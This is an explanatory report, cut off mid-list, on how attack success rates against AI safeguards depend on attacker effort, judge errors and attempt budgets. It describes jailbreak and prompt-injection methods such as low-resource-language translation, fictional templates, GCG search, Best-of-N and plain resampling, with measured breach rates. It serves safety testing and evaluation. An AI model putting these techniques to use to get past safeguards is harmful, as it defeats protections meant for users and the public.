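# Reporting attack success on AI systems as a function of attacker effort

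## Attack success rates and attacker effort

The attack success rate (ASR) is the figure that developers and researchers most often give for how well an AI system resists misuse. Testers try to get the system to answer a set of harmful requests and report the share for which they succeed. That share depends heavily on how hard they try. A system that resists one attempt per request may answer most requests after a hundred attempts at each, and a percentage alone doesn't show how many attempts the testers made. Testers can instead report the probability of success at each level of effort, an approach that computer-security researchers proposed for conventional systems in 1993.

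### Attacks, safeguards and judges

A large language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that replies to the text it is given (the prompt). Developers add safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop misuse of the model, such as training it to refuse some requests, filtering prompts and replies, and banning accounts that misuse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seventeen kinds of technical safeguard and concludes that such measures do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts.

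Red teaming is the deliberate search for a system's weaknesses by people or programs acting as attackers. Two kinds of attack are common. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a prompt to get past the safeguards and obtain a harmful answer. A universal jailbreak is a single method that does this for most requests in a domain. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, who hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the system will read while working for someone else. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take actions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests for it by giving an agent an ordinary task and planting a malicious one in the data. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted task. The calculations below are the same for both kinds of attack, and "request" means whatever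 the attacker wants done.

A judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, decides whether each attempt worked. A breach is an attempt that gets past the safeguard under a stated definition of success. The measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored eight attacks on three small models in several ways. One attack translated the requests into languages that are scarce in training data. It succeeded on 96.0% of requests under a keyword rule, which counts every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but on only 2.7% when the judge was a language model instructed to look for specific and convincing answers. The researchers then read one model's final replies and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English.

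*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that published attack success rates usually give the share of attack goals that testers achieved, however many attempts each goal took. The name is a little misleading, since it suggests a share of attacks. Both usages exist, so a report has to state whether it is counting goals or attempts. The notation ASR@k removes some of the ambiguity because it means the share of goals that testers achieved at least once within k attempts. ASR@1 and ASR@100 have different estimands (the true quantities that measurements are meant to estimate), and some published comparisons are flawed because they compare one kind of rate with the other.

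### Why a refusal may not last

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one.

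A refusal is therefore the outcome of a series of draws, and another series may come out differently. Suppose, as a hypothetical figure, that replies beginning with a refusal hold 95% of the probability for some harmful request. On average, one reply in twenty will begin some other way, and some of those will go on to answer. An attacker who meets a refusal can try again by sending the same words in a new conversation.

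In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often a model's response to the same harmful prompt changes between runs. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, twenty times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (a seed is the number that starts the random draw). A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. Some of this variation comes from mixing temperatures, but with the temperature fixed at 1.0, changing the seed alone changed the label on 12.6% to 23.6% of prompts. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, the label changed on 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen attributes these changes to small rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge.

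Most prompts got the same label every time, and those whose labels varied were concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than sixteen of its twenty replies shared a label. By this test, 89% of the prompts about copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the fifteen about self-harm were.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open model, in their original wording and without a jailbreak. With one reply per request, none of their three judges found a success. With 100 replies per request, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under the language-model judge. One author, reading the replies informally, estimated about 42%. Much of the keyword figure comes from incoherent replies that contained no refusal, so the lower figures are more trustworthy.

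### From one attempt to many

Let p be the probability that one attempt on a given request succeeds. Suppose that attempts are independent of one another and that p does not change. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is whatever is left over:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

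If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success reaches about 60% by the ninetieth attempt, as Nguyen and colleagues note, although the attack is no more likely to succeed on the ninetieth attempt than on the first.

In the formula, p is the probability of success for a particular request. It varies from one request to another, so a system's overall ASR can't replace it. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreak results, therefore gives each request its own success probability. The example below uses invented figures to show how this affects the result.

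Two safeguards face the same 100 harmful requests. Safeguard A fails 5% of the time on every one of them. Safeguard B always fails on 5 particular requests and never fails on the other 95. A test with one attempt per request gives 5% for B and, on average, 5% for A. Further attempts separate them:

| Attempts per request | Requests breached, safeguard A (expected) | Requests breached, safeguard B |
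|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 5% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 5% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5% |

The last entry for A is 1 − 0.95^100. B's entries stay the same after the first attempt, because further attempts don't change which requests fail.

The two safeguards also need different fixes. Limiting each request to ten attempts would hold breaches of A to about 40% of requests. The limit would not help B, which fails on its five weak requests at the first attempt, so the developer has to find and fix those five. A second round of single attempts would hint at which kind of safeguard the developer has, since B would fail on the same five requests again and A would fail on a different handful.

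A and B differ in their effort-to-breach curves, which give the probability that a breach has occurred by each level of effort. Effort can be counted in attempts, hours, computation or money. With attempts as the unit, the curve is ASR@k for every k, and the table gives five points on it for each safeguard. A's curve rises almost to 100%, while B's is flat. A single success rate is one point on such a curve. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, similarly criticizes yes-or-no results because they treat a model breached on the third attempt the same as one breached only after twenty failed attempts.

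A and B are the two extremes. For a fixed k above 1, 1 − (1 − p)^k rises more and more slowly as p grows, so for a given average p, the average chance of a breach across requests is highest when every request has the same p. It cannot be lower than the average p, because k attempts are never worse for the attacker than one. If the attempts on each request are independent and equally likely to succeed, an ASR@1 of 5% therefore only limits ASR@100 to between 5% and 99.4%.

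Measured systems fall inside the range. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan ran on Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken. Strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If p were 4.7% for every target, the formula would give about 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred. The measured curve starts close to A's and then falls well below it, as one would expect if some targets were much harder than others or if later attempts largely repeated earlier ones.

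CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, found a similar shortfall from a much higher initial success rate. The average over five malicious tasks rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. If every attempt at each task had carried an independent 57% chance of success, a breach would have been almost certain well before the twenty-fifth attempt.

The curve can even change shape while its first point barely moves. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies to each of 100 harmful prompts from Llama 2 chat models under each of many sampling settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies climbed with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered p on many prompts and raised it slightly above zero on others, and even a small p can give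 a good chance of at least one success in 49 draws. In effect, the model moved from the pattern of safeguard B towards that of safeguard A.

### Choices that shape the curve

Testers who set out to measure a curve have to settle several matters first, and each of them affects what they get.

A curve that plots attack success against the number of attempts may rank attacks quite differently from one that plots it against money or hours. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack filled in a fixed fictional template, while another ran 250 steps of a computer search. Each then took one reply from the target model, so they required the same effort measured in replies, even though the second used far more computation.

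The attempt budget is the largest effort allowed per request or per test, and it determines where the curve ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* charts the success rates that developers report for prompt injections within ten attempts. The rates fall over successive models but remain relatively high. Such a chart would show safeguard A at 40% and omit the 99.4% it reaches with more attempts.

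The stopping rule can also change the share of attempts that succeed. Many testers stop working on a request after its first breach, which saves effort and does not affect ASR@k. With a budget of 100 attempts per request and no early stopping, 500 of 10,000 attempts on safeguard B succeed, or 5%. If the testers stop at each first breach, they make 9,505 attempts on the same safeguard, of which 5 succeed, or about 0.05%.

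The order of attacks matters because real attempts are seldom interchangeable. If only one of a tester's twenty methods works, the breach could come anywhere from the first attempt to the twentieth, depending on when the tester tries that method. Attackers also learn from refusals and reword their prompts, which violates the formula's assumption that attempts are independent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety testing, warns that near-duplicate prompts, independently sampled variations and adaptive attacks all produce different curves. It also cautions that its own curves for p of 1%, 3% and 5% are only mathematical illustrations.

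Finally, the attack success rate depends on what counts as a breach. Topol grades replies on five levels, from incoherent output to direct compliance, and counts the top two as breaches. A reply that declines the overall goal but supplies working steps towards it is therefore a breach, while an encyclopedic account of the subject is not. A stricter or looser threshold would shift the whole curve, as would a different rule for combining attempts. *The Great Pretender* considers counting a request as breached only if every attempt on it succeeds, which suits measuring an attack's reliability. Under that rule, safeguard A scores 0.25% after two attempts and B still scores 5%, so A now looks safer.

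The judge's errors also accumulate over attempts, by the same formula. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies as breaches (again an invented figure) and its errors are independent, then after 100 attempts per request it will have reported a breach on about 63% of requests, even if the safeguard never failed.

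## How the attempt budget changes what a success rate measures

ASR@1 and ASR@100 estimate different quantities, so a larger attempt budget changes what a success rate measures. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons mix such quantities or measure them badly, so they poorly support claims that one model is safer than another or that one attack is stronger.

### Estimates and estimands

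They explain the problem with an imagined clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. These percentages are facts about the patients in the trial, but the claim that the new treatment is better also covers other patients, for whom they are only estimates. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old, nobody would accept the result, however many patients took part. Comparing attack success rates at different attempt budgets is the same mistake, with attempts in place of years.

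Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The estimands must be quantities that make sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each measured rate must be a valid measurement of its estimand. A confidence interval can't establish either condition because it accounts only for sampling error.

To state an estimand, testers need what the researchers call a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

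- The success criterion, s, equals 1 if a reply to a given request counts as undesirable behaviour and 0 if it does not.
- The goal distribution, D, is the population of harmful requests that the test is meant to represent, with the probability of each.
- The conditions, C, cover what the attacker knows, controls and can spend, such as whether they can change the model's sampling settings.

In an actual test, testers use a judge in place of s and a list of requests in place of D. They also need a rule for combining the results of the attempts on each request. ASR@1 and ASR@k use two common rules, and other rules give different numbers.

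Suppose one prompt template works on 30 of 100 requests and a second works on 25 different ones. The average success rate per template is 27.5%, the best template's rate is 30%, and at least one of the two works on 55% of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that well-known papers have used the label "Top-1" for both of the last two quantities.

Most attacks have settings of their own, so the same choice arises within a single attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that success rates vary substantially across the settings of two families of attack tested on three open models. It recommends publishing the gap between the best setting and the average one, as well as the share of requests for which at least one setting succeeded. The success rate of a best setting chosen after the fact is a maximum over many tries, even if each try used one reply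 per request.

### The best of 392 replies against a single reply

Chouldechova and colleagues' main case study is a 2023 paper by Huang and others, who attacked Llama 2 13B Chat by varying its sampling settings. Their method had a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search for text to add to a request. Huang's team concluded that their method was more effective.

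The two methods were given very different numbers of replies. Huang's team drew eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge graded that one. For GCG, they ran 500 search steps and then drew a single reply. If each reply has even a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 independent draws is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

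The 0.89 is weak evidence of how often single replies succeed. If 89% of requests had at least one success among 392 replies, the share of all replies that succeeded could be anywhere from 0.2%, if each breached request had only one success, to 89%, if every reply to those requests succeeded. GCG's 31% falls inside that range. Huang's method may still be better, but the published figures don't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a closer comparison, taking 392 of the 500 texts that GCG produced during its search and counting a request as breached if any of them worked.

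Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from repetition alone. An earlier comparison by Chu and others gave each of 17 attack methods about 50 tries per request but sent the unaltered requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, 31% of the unaltered requests succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to the same model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In the original comparison, the best attack method reached 88% on this model, give or take four points, and most of the others scored below 60%.

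The 83% and the 88% come from different judges. The researchers expect the two judges to agree on most replies but did not test this, so a five-point gap means little. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result is not evidence that plain repetition would work as well against a current model. Many of the requests were also hardly harmful. The researchers judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break the relevant usage policy in one case, clearly not break it in two, and be borderline in seven. Easy requests inflate both percentages, so the comparison between them is more informative than either figure alone.

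Despite these caveats, a new attack scored on the best of k tries must succeed more often than the unaltered request repeated k times. Otherwise the extra tries may account for the whole gain.

### Rankings that depend on how testers arrange the attempts

Nguyen and colleagues produced a reversal of this kind on purpose. On Vicuna-7B, another small and old model, they compared an attack that places the request in a fixed fictional template with one that rewords the request repeatedly. In the first comparison, the template got one reply per request, while the rewording attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, for up to 25 replies. Rewording had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. In the second comparison, the template got five replies and the rewording attack got one search of up to five rounds. The template then had the higher success rate, 66% to 16%.

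In the second round, the rewording attack ran only one search, which gave it fewer starting points as well as fewer replies, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A rough calculation suggests that the number of searches alone could explain most of the drop. If one search succeeds on 16% of requests, five independent searches would succeed on at most 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. That is close to the observed 64%, given that the test had only 50 requests. The researchers did not repeat the runs and claim no statistical significance. Even when attacks have equal budgets, their ranking might hold only at that budget, because one attack's success rate can overtake another's as the number of attempts grows.

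The choice of judge affected the rankings as much as the budget did. Across eight attacks and three models, the average success rate was 68.3% under the keyword rule, 20.0% under a trained classifier and 26.8% under a language model with written scoring instructions. Neither the classifier nor the language model was consistently stricter. The fictional template's success rate was 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the language model, while the rate for translated requests was 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the language model. In the earlier finding, a hundred repetitions breached 100% of requests under one judge and 50% under another. Those two rates therefore measure different quantities, because a reply without a refusal is not necessarily a useful harmful reply.

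### Success rates that change when the test is repeated

Two runs of the same test with the same budget can also disagree. *The Great Pretender* traces some of this to the judge, which is often a language model whose verdicts vary randomly. The study tested four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Its all-or-nothing rule here counts a success only if all k verdicts are "harmful". Raising k from one to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven combinations of attack, model and judge, but the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

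The decline came entirely from the judge's temperature. At temperature zero, the judge repeated its verdicts, so the rate was the same for k = 1 and k = 10. At temperature 1.0, the rate for one attack with ten required verdicts was 32%, compared with 86% at temperature zero. Some of these results use only ten requests, so one changed outcome moves the rate by ten points. The paper also warns that the models had limited safety training.

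The direction of the error depends on the counting rule. If a judge flags a borderline reply half the time (an invented figure), the reply counts as a success 99.9% of the time under a rule that needs at least one flag in ten verdicts, and 0.1% of the time under a rule that needs all ten. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes this variation, but the judge can still give the same wrong verdict every time.

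Attacks that search for a working prompt also add randomness, sometimes more than the judge does. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), researchers ran the same search three times against an undefended model, changing only the random seed, and compared which requests each run breached. The correlation between runs averaged 0.62, where 1 would mean the same requests every time. The correlation was 0.93 between two sets of judge verdicts on identical replies, taking the majority within each set. When the search adds more randomness than the judge, repeating the verdicts does little to steady the success rate, so testers have to repeat the attack.

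### How a judge's errors accumulate

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. If a fraction α of replies is truly harmful, the measured rate for single replies is on average

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Over k attempts, the judge's false alarms accumulate along with real breaches. If a reply is harmful with probability p, the judge flags it with probability r = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − (1 − r)^k. If the safeguard never fails, p is zero and this chance becomes 1 − (1 − FPR)^k, which comes entirely from false alarms.

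The table applies it to a perfect safeguard, so every reported breach is false. The first two error rates are invented. The third is the lowest that Mu (2026) found in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, which compared six widely used judges with human labels.

| False positive rate per reply | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32.4% |
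| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 86.0% |
| 3.9% | 3.9% | 32.8% | 98.1% | over 99.9% |

A judge that mislabels one harmless reply in 200 as a breach would report breaches on about 39% of requests after a hundred attempts at each, even if every reply were harmless. Testers could easily mistake the rising rate for evidence that the safeguard weakens with repeated attempts.

The last row probably overstates the problem for a model that mostly refuses, because Mu measured the 3.9% on 330 replies that excluded outright refusals, which are the easiest replies to judge. However, the same judge's false positive rate was higher, at 5.8%, on a second set of 400 replies that included refusals.

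The table also assumes that the judge's errors are independent, which they often aren't. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a study of choosing correct answers from many candidates, notes that a judge that wrongly accepts an answer tends to accept it again, and that other judges tend to make the same mistake. If all of a judge's errors fell on a few confusingly worded requests, false breaches would stay at 0.5% of requests however many attempts the testers made. The 39% is therefore the upper end of a range, for the same reason that safeguard A's curve was the upper limit for a given single-attempt rate.

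False alarms matter most on the requests that the model resists best. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.5%. About 10% of its flags are false on a request where 5% of replies are harmful, but about 85% are false on a request where only 0.1% are harmful, because there are so few real breaches. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematics. When people rechecked solutions that an automatic checker had accepted, they found more errors in those for problems that had needed many samples before any solution passed. The high-effort end of an effort-to-breach curve consists largely of such late successes, so it needs the most checking by hand.

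*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how judge errors can change a ranking of attacks. The researchers collected human labels for 6,642 replies from five attacks on four open models. One attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. In the comparison they highlight, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correction and the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful. They labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, and 22% of these were harmful. Their finding that judges do little better than a coin flip therefore applies to replies that one judge had already flagged, rightly or wrongly, and not to ordinary refusals, though the flagged replies are still the ones that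 decide a best-of-k result.

Multiplying by precision can overcorrect when a request has several flagged replies. If each flag independently has a 22% chance of being right, a request with five flags has a 71% chance of being a real breach. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrects for false positives by estimating the chance that at least one flagged reply is truly harmful. Repeated sampling remained highly effective after this correction and was often less affected by false positives than single attempts were, because most runs contained several harmful replies. The accumulation of errors therefore does not show that gains from repetition are generally false, but it is a reason to check how many flags each request has, which testers cannot do if they stop at the first flag.

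### Correcting for the judge

A judge with the same overall accuracy on two models can still make one look safer than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each model's replies are truly harmful and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 46% for model A and 60% for model B, solely because the judge makes different errors on each model. These figures imply a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on A, compared with 90% and 30% on B.

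Real judges behave differently across models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper by Andriushchenko and others in which judges often mistook one older model's distinctive refusals for compliance. In the same paper, a rule-based judge made Claude Haiku look safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with attack success rates of 24% and 40%, but a language-model judge reversed the order, with rates of 64% and 36%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. In samples split evenly between harmful and harmless replies, one classifier correctly judged 45% of the replies that Llama 3.1 8B gave to plain requests and up to 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. An attack that fills its prompts with odd characters may also draw garbled replies that a judge misreads. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask for a judge's error rates separately for each model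 and each attack.

Once testers know those rates, they can solve the earlier equation for α. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening by Rogan and Gladen:

corrected rate = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For model A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60, and for model B (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60. Both equal 0.50, the true value.

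Using one pair of error rates for both models saves labelling effort, but it can widen a false gap between them. With the averages, a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%, the corrected rates become 38% for A and 62% for B, and the false gap grows from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this error grows as the judge gets weaker, because any mismatch in the error rates is divided by TPR − FPR. In a test on biology questions, shared error rates led to a confident conclusion that the better of two models was worse.

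The same trouble appears when testers apply error rates measured on one set of replies to another set. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models and counted success per reply. Measured against human labels, its judge flagged 37.9% of safe replies and missed 16.4% of harmful ones. In the benchmark, the judge flagged only 11.08% of replies to unaltered requests and 18.65% of replies to attacks. Putting the 11.08% into the formula with those error rates gives a corrected rate of about minus 59%, which is impossible. The labelled replies must have differed from the benchmark's, most likely by being harder to judge, so error rates measured on them cannot correct the benchmark's results.

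Labelling replies takes time, and the correction adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in TPR and FPR. In one of their examples, with a measured rate of 30%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, testers need about 200 labelled replies to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points, even with unlimited test data. Large attempt budgets require more labels, because small false positive rates then matter. If a judge makes no mistakes on 600 harmless replies, testers can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below about 0.5%, which is still consistent with the 39% in the table.

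The correction must also match the unit that the testers report. The judge's error rates for single replies can correct a share of replies, but correcting ASR@k requires its error rates for whole requests at that k. When a safeguard holds well, having people read every flagged reply may be simpler. This removes the false alarms, except where the readers make mistakes, but leaves the harmful replies that the judge missed.

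### When testers only want examples

One objection is that red teaming was never meant to produce measurements. Many red teams look for failures to show developers weaknesses nobody had thought of. Chouldechova and colleagues accept the point and limit their argument to success rates that someone might compare. They mention that Anthropic has described red teaming as a qualitative method that can come before quantitative tests.

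One successful attack is enough to show that a failure is possible. If a person reads the system's reply and confirms that it contains what the safeguard was supposed to withhold, the weakness exists, whether the attack took one attempt or ten thousand. To support this claim, testers need a clear success criterion and a correct verdict on that reply, but no goal distribution or attempt budget. A developer can start work on a fix straight away.

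The number of breaches found means little without knowing how much effort went into finding them. If a red team finds twelve breaches in an old version of a safeguard and three in a new one, the drop could come from a better safeguard, fewer attempts or a stricter judge. Effort matters even more when a search finds nothing, because no breach in ten thousand attempts is much stronger evidence that the safeguard works than no breach in ten.

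## Choosing a unit of attacker effort

In the early 1990s, official standards such as the US Department of Defense's "Orange Book" ranked computer systems by the security precautions in their design. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst et al., 1993) objected that owners cannot tell from a high rank how well a system will hold up under attack. Reliability engineers already measured the probability that a system would run for a given time without an accidental failure. The paper proposed measuring security in the same way, with the attacker's effort in place of time.

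### From time to failure to effort to breach

The proposal rests on an analogy between accidents and attacks:

| Reliability | Security |
|---|---|
| A failure, when the system does something unacceptable | A breach, when it violates its security requirements |
| A fault, which causes failures | A vulnerability, which makes breaches possible |
| The conditions of normal use | Normal use plus the attackers and their behaviour |
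| Time to the next failure | Effort to the next breach |

Reliability engineers use time as a unit because it roughly tracks the stress on a system, and they use other units when it doesn't. For a nuclear reactor's protection system, they may count failures per demand rather than per year, because the number of emergencies in a year is not a property of the protection system.

Clock time is a poor measure of the stress on a system when the threat is deliberate. Even a weak system can go years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Attackers can do much of their work out of sight, for example by practising on a different system. Someone who plants a hidden flaw during development does nearly all the work before the system is in use. Littlewood and colleagues also consider an attacker who bribes an employee. The attacker spends the whole bribe at once, and the chance of success depends on its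 size, so there is no period over which to measure a failure rate.

Effort covers all these cases, but it is hard to define. It would have to reflect money, elapsed time, and the attacker's experience and ability. The paper later raises further difficulties, most of which also apply to AI safeguards.

Some systems may withstand unlimited effort, in which case the effort-to-breach curve levels off below 100%, as safeguard B's did at 5%. The chance of success per unit of effort may also fall during an attack if attackers try their best ideas first, or rise if they learn from their failures. These effects might cancel out, but in 1993 nobody had the data to tell.

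Nor is it clear that testers can add up the efforts of different attackers. If n attackers are alike and independent, and succeed purely at random, the probability that all of them fail is

exp(−λ(e₁ + … + eₙ))

where eᵢ is the effort of attacker i and λ is a constant rate of success. Only the total matters in this formula, so a thousand people who try for an hour each are as dangerous as one person who tries for a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubted this. A crowd might keep repeating the same few ideas, while a persistent attacker builds up knowledge of the system.

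Failed attempts can be valuable too. An attacker who has ruled out most of the possible passwords could sell the list of wrong guesses to someone else, who would then need less effort. Owners and attackers can also reasonably give different probabilities for the same event, because owners don't see every breach and attackers don't know in advance which attacks will work.

The researchers called for controlled experiments in which volunteers attack a real system. The doctoral thesis *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996) describes two such experiments, apparently the first. The attacks went through three phases, and most attacks occurred in the "standard attack phase". Statistical tests did not rule out a constant chance of success per unit of effort during that phase, but they did not confirm it either.

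### The units that testers use

Nobody has found a single scale for effort, so testers pick something they can count.

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How often an attacker has to face the safeguard and risk detection | Skill, and any work before the first attempt |
| Conversation turns | Gradual pressure within a conversation | Parallel conversations, and planning between turns |
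| Strategies | How many different ideas an attacker needs | The work that goes into each idea |
| Expert hours | Skill, thinking and learning | Differences between experts, and automated work |
| Tokens or computation | Automated search, including offline preparation | Human skill and account bans |
| Money | Anything with a price, if testers include it | Unpaid work, and skills that are not for sale |

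Attempts are the easiest unit to count. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance of a break within one attempt for 54 models, in separate tests of chemical and biological misuse. In November 2026, the chemical figure was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. The tests include both single messages and longer conversations, so one attempt can involve quite different amounts of work.

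The difference matters because models that resist single messages equally well may not resist conversations equally well. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares the two kinds of attack on 15 models. Single messages succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4, while longer conversations succeeded 11.16% and 24.68% of the time. Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-message rate of the 15 models, but another model had the lowest conversation rate, at 7.89%. Extra turns don't always help the attacker. Attacks on three of Amazon's Nova models succeeded less often in conversations than as single messages.

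Counting strategies separates new ideas from repeats, but testers have to decide what counts as a separate strategy. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 core strategies, which combine with other techniques into more than 100 million variants. An attacker who tries a thousand variants could therefore be counted as using 23 strategies or a thousand.

Expert hours include the thinking between attempts. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team had found universal jailbreaks in every leading model it tested, but that finding them took much more work than before. A success rate of 100% cannot show that change. However, a specialist can do more in an hour than a novice. Hours also don't account for parallel work. Ten experts working for one day spend as many hours as one expert working for ten days, but they leave the developer less time to notice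 and respond.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) measures the effort of automated attacks in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations, so testers can measure the target model, the judge and any attacking model on the same scale, whatever hardware they use.

Their results show that two units can rank models differently. They ran up to ten steps of the GCG search against two open models. The attack succeeded on 67% of requests to Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, which has 4 billion parameters and extra safety training, and on 73% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion, so the smaller model is slightly safer by success rate. But breaching half of the requests took an average of 189 trillion operations per request on the smaller model and about 400 trillion on the larger, so the larger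 model is more than twice as safe by computation. Much of this gap comes from size alone, because each step against a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 1.75 times as much computation as a step against a 4-billion-parameter one. An attacker who has to run the model does need that extra computation, but it is not evidence that the model is better at refusing.

The ranking of attacks can also depend on the unit of effort. Against one version of Tulu 3, another open model, an attack that rewrites its prompts succeeded on 75% of requests within ten steps, and one that picks from fixed templates succeeded on 67%. But the template attack needed about half as much computation as the rewriting attack to succeed on 50% of requests.

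Computation also includes offline preparation. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared attack text on one open model and then used it on another, where it succeeded on 15% of requests. A tester who counted only attempts on the second model would have missed most of the work.

Token counts are a simpler substitute for measuring computation. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) plots attack success against token use and finds that several attacks achieve competitive success rates with far fewer tokens than the attacks that use the most. A large model uses more computation per token than a small one, so token counts work best when the models are the same.

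Combining effort and success rate into one number can give the same score to attacks that need different defences. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives each successful attack a score between 0.8 and 1, with lower scores for attacks that took more steps. An attack that succeeds immediately on 80% of requests then gets the same average, 0.8, as one that succeeds on every request but always at the last permitted step.

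Measuring effort in money can account for bans, which the other units mostly ignore. Suppose an attempt costs one cent and a new account costs $5. Safeguard X lets through 2% of attempts and never bans anyone. Safeguard Y lets through 5% but bans the account after every attempt it blocks. On average, breaching X takes 50 attempts and costs about $5.50, while breaching Y takes 20 attempts and costs about $100, because each attempt on Y needs a new account. Y is therefore more expensive to breach, even though X looks safer when effort is measured in attempts.

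The effort needed to find an attack can also be very different from the effort needed to use it. A universal jailbreak may take weeks to find and then work for anyone who can copy and paste. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks partly by how easy they are to deploy. An effort-to-breach curve for the search does not measure this ease of use.

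### How FAR.AI prices a universal jailbreak

The most detailed attempt to use money comes from FAR.AI, the nonprofit research organisation where Timm and colleagues produced their leaderboard. They estimate what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak. Their tests cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The search goes as follows:

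1. The testers build a pool of candidate attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources. They drew 1,000 candidates at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand.
2. They screen every candidate on eight harmful requests per domain. A candidate stays in the running for a domain if it succeeds on at least four.
3. They test the survivors on 24 different requests per domain, again with a pass mark of 50%.
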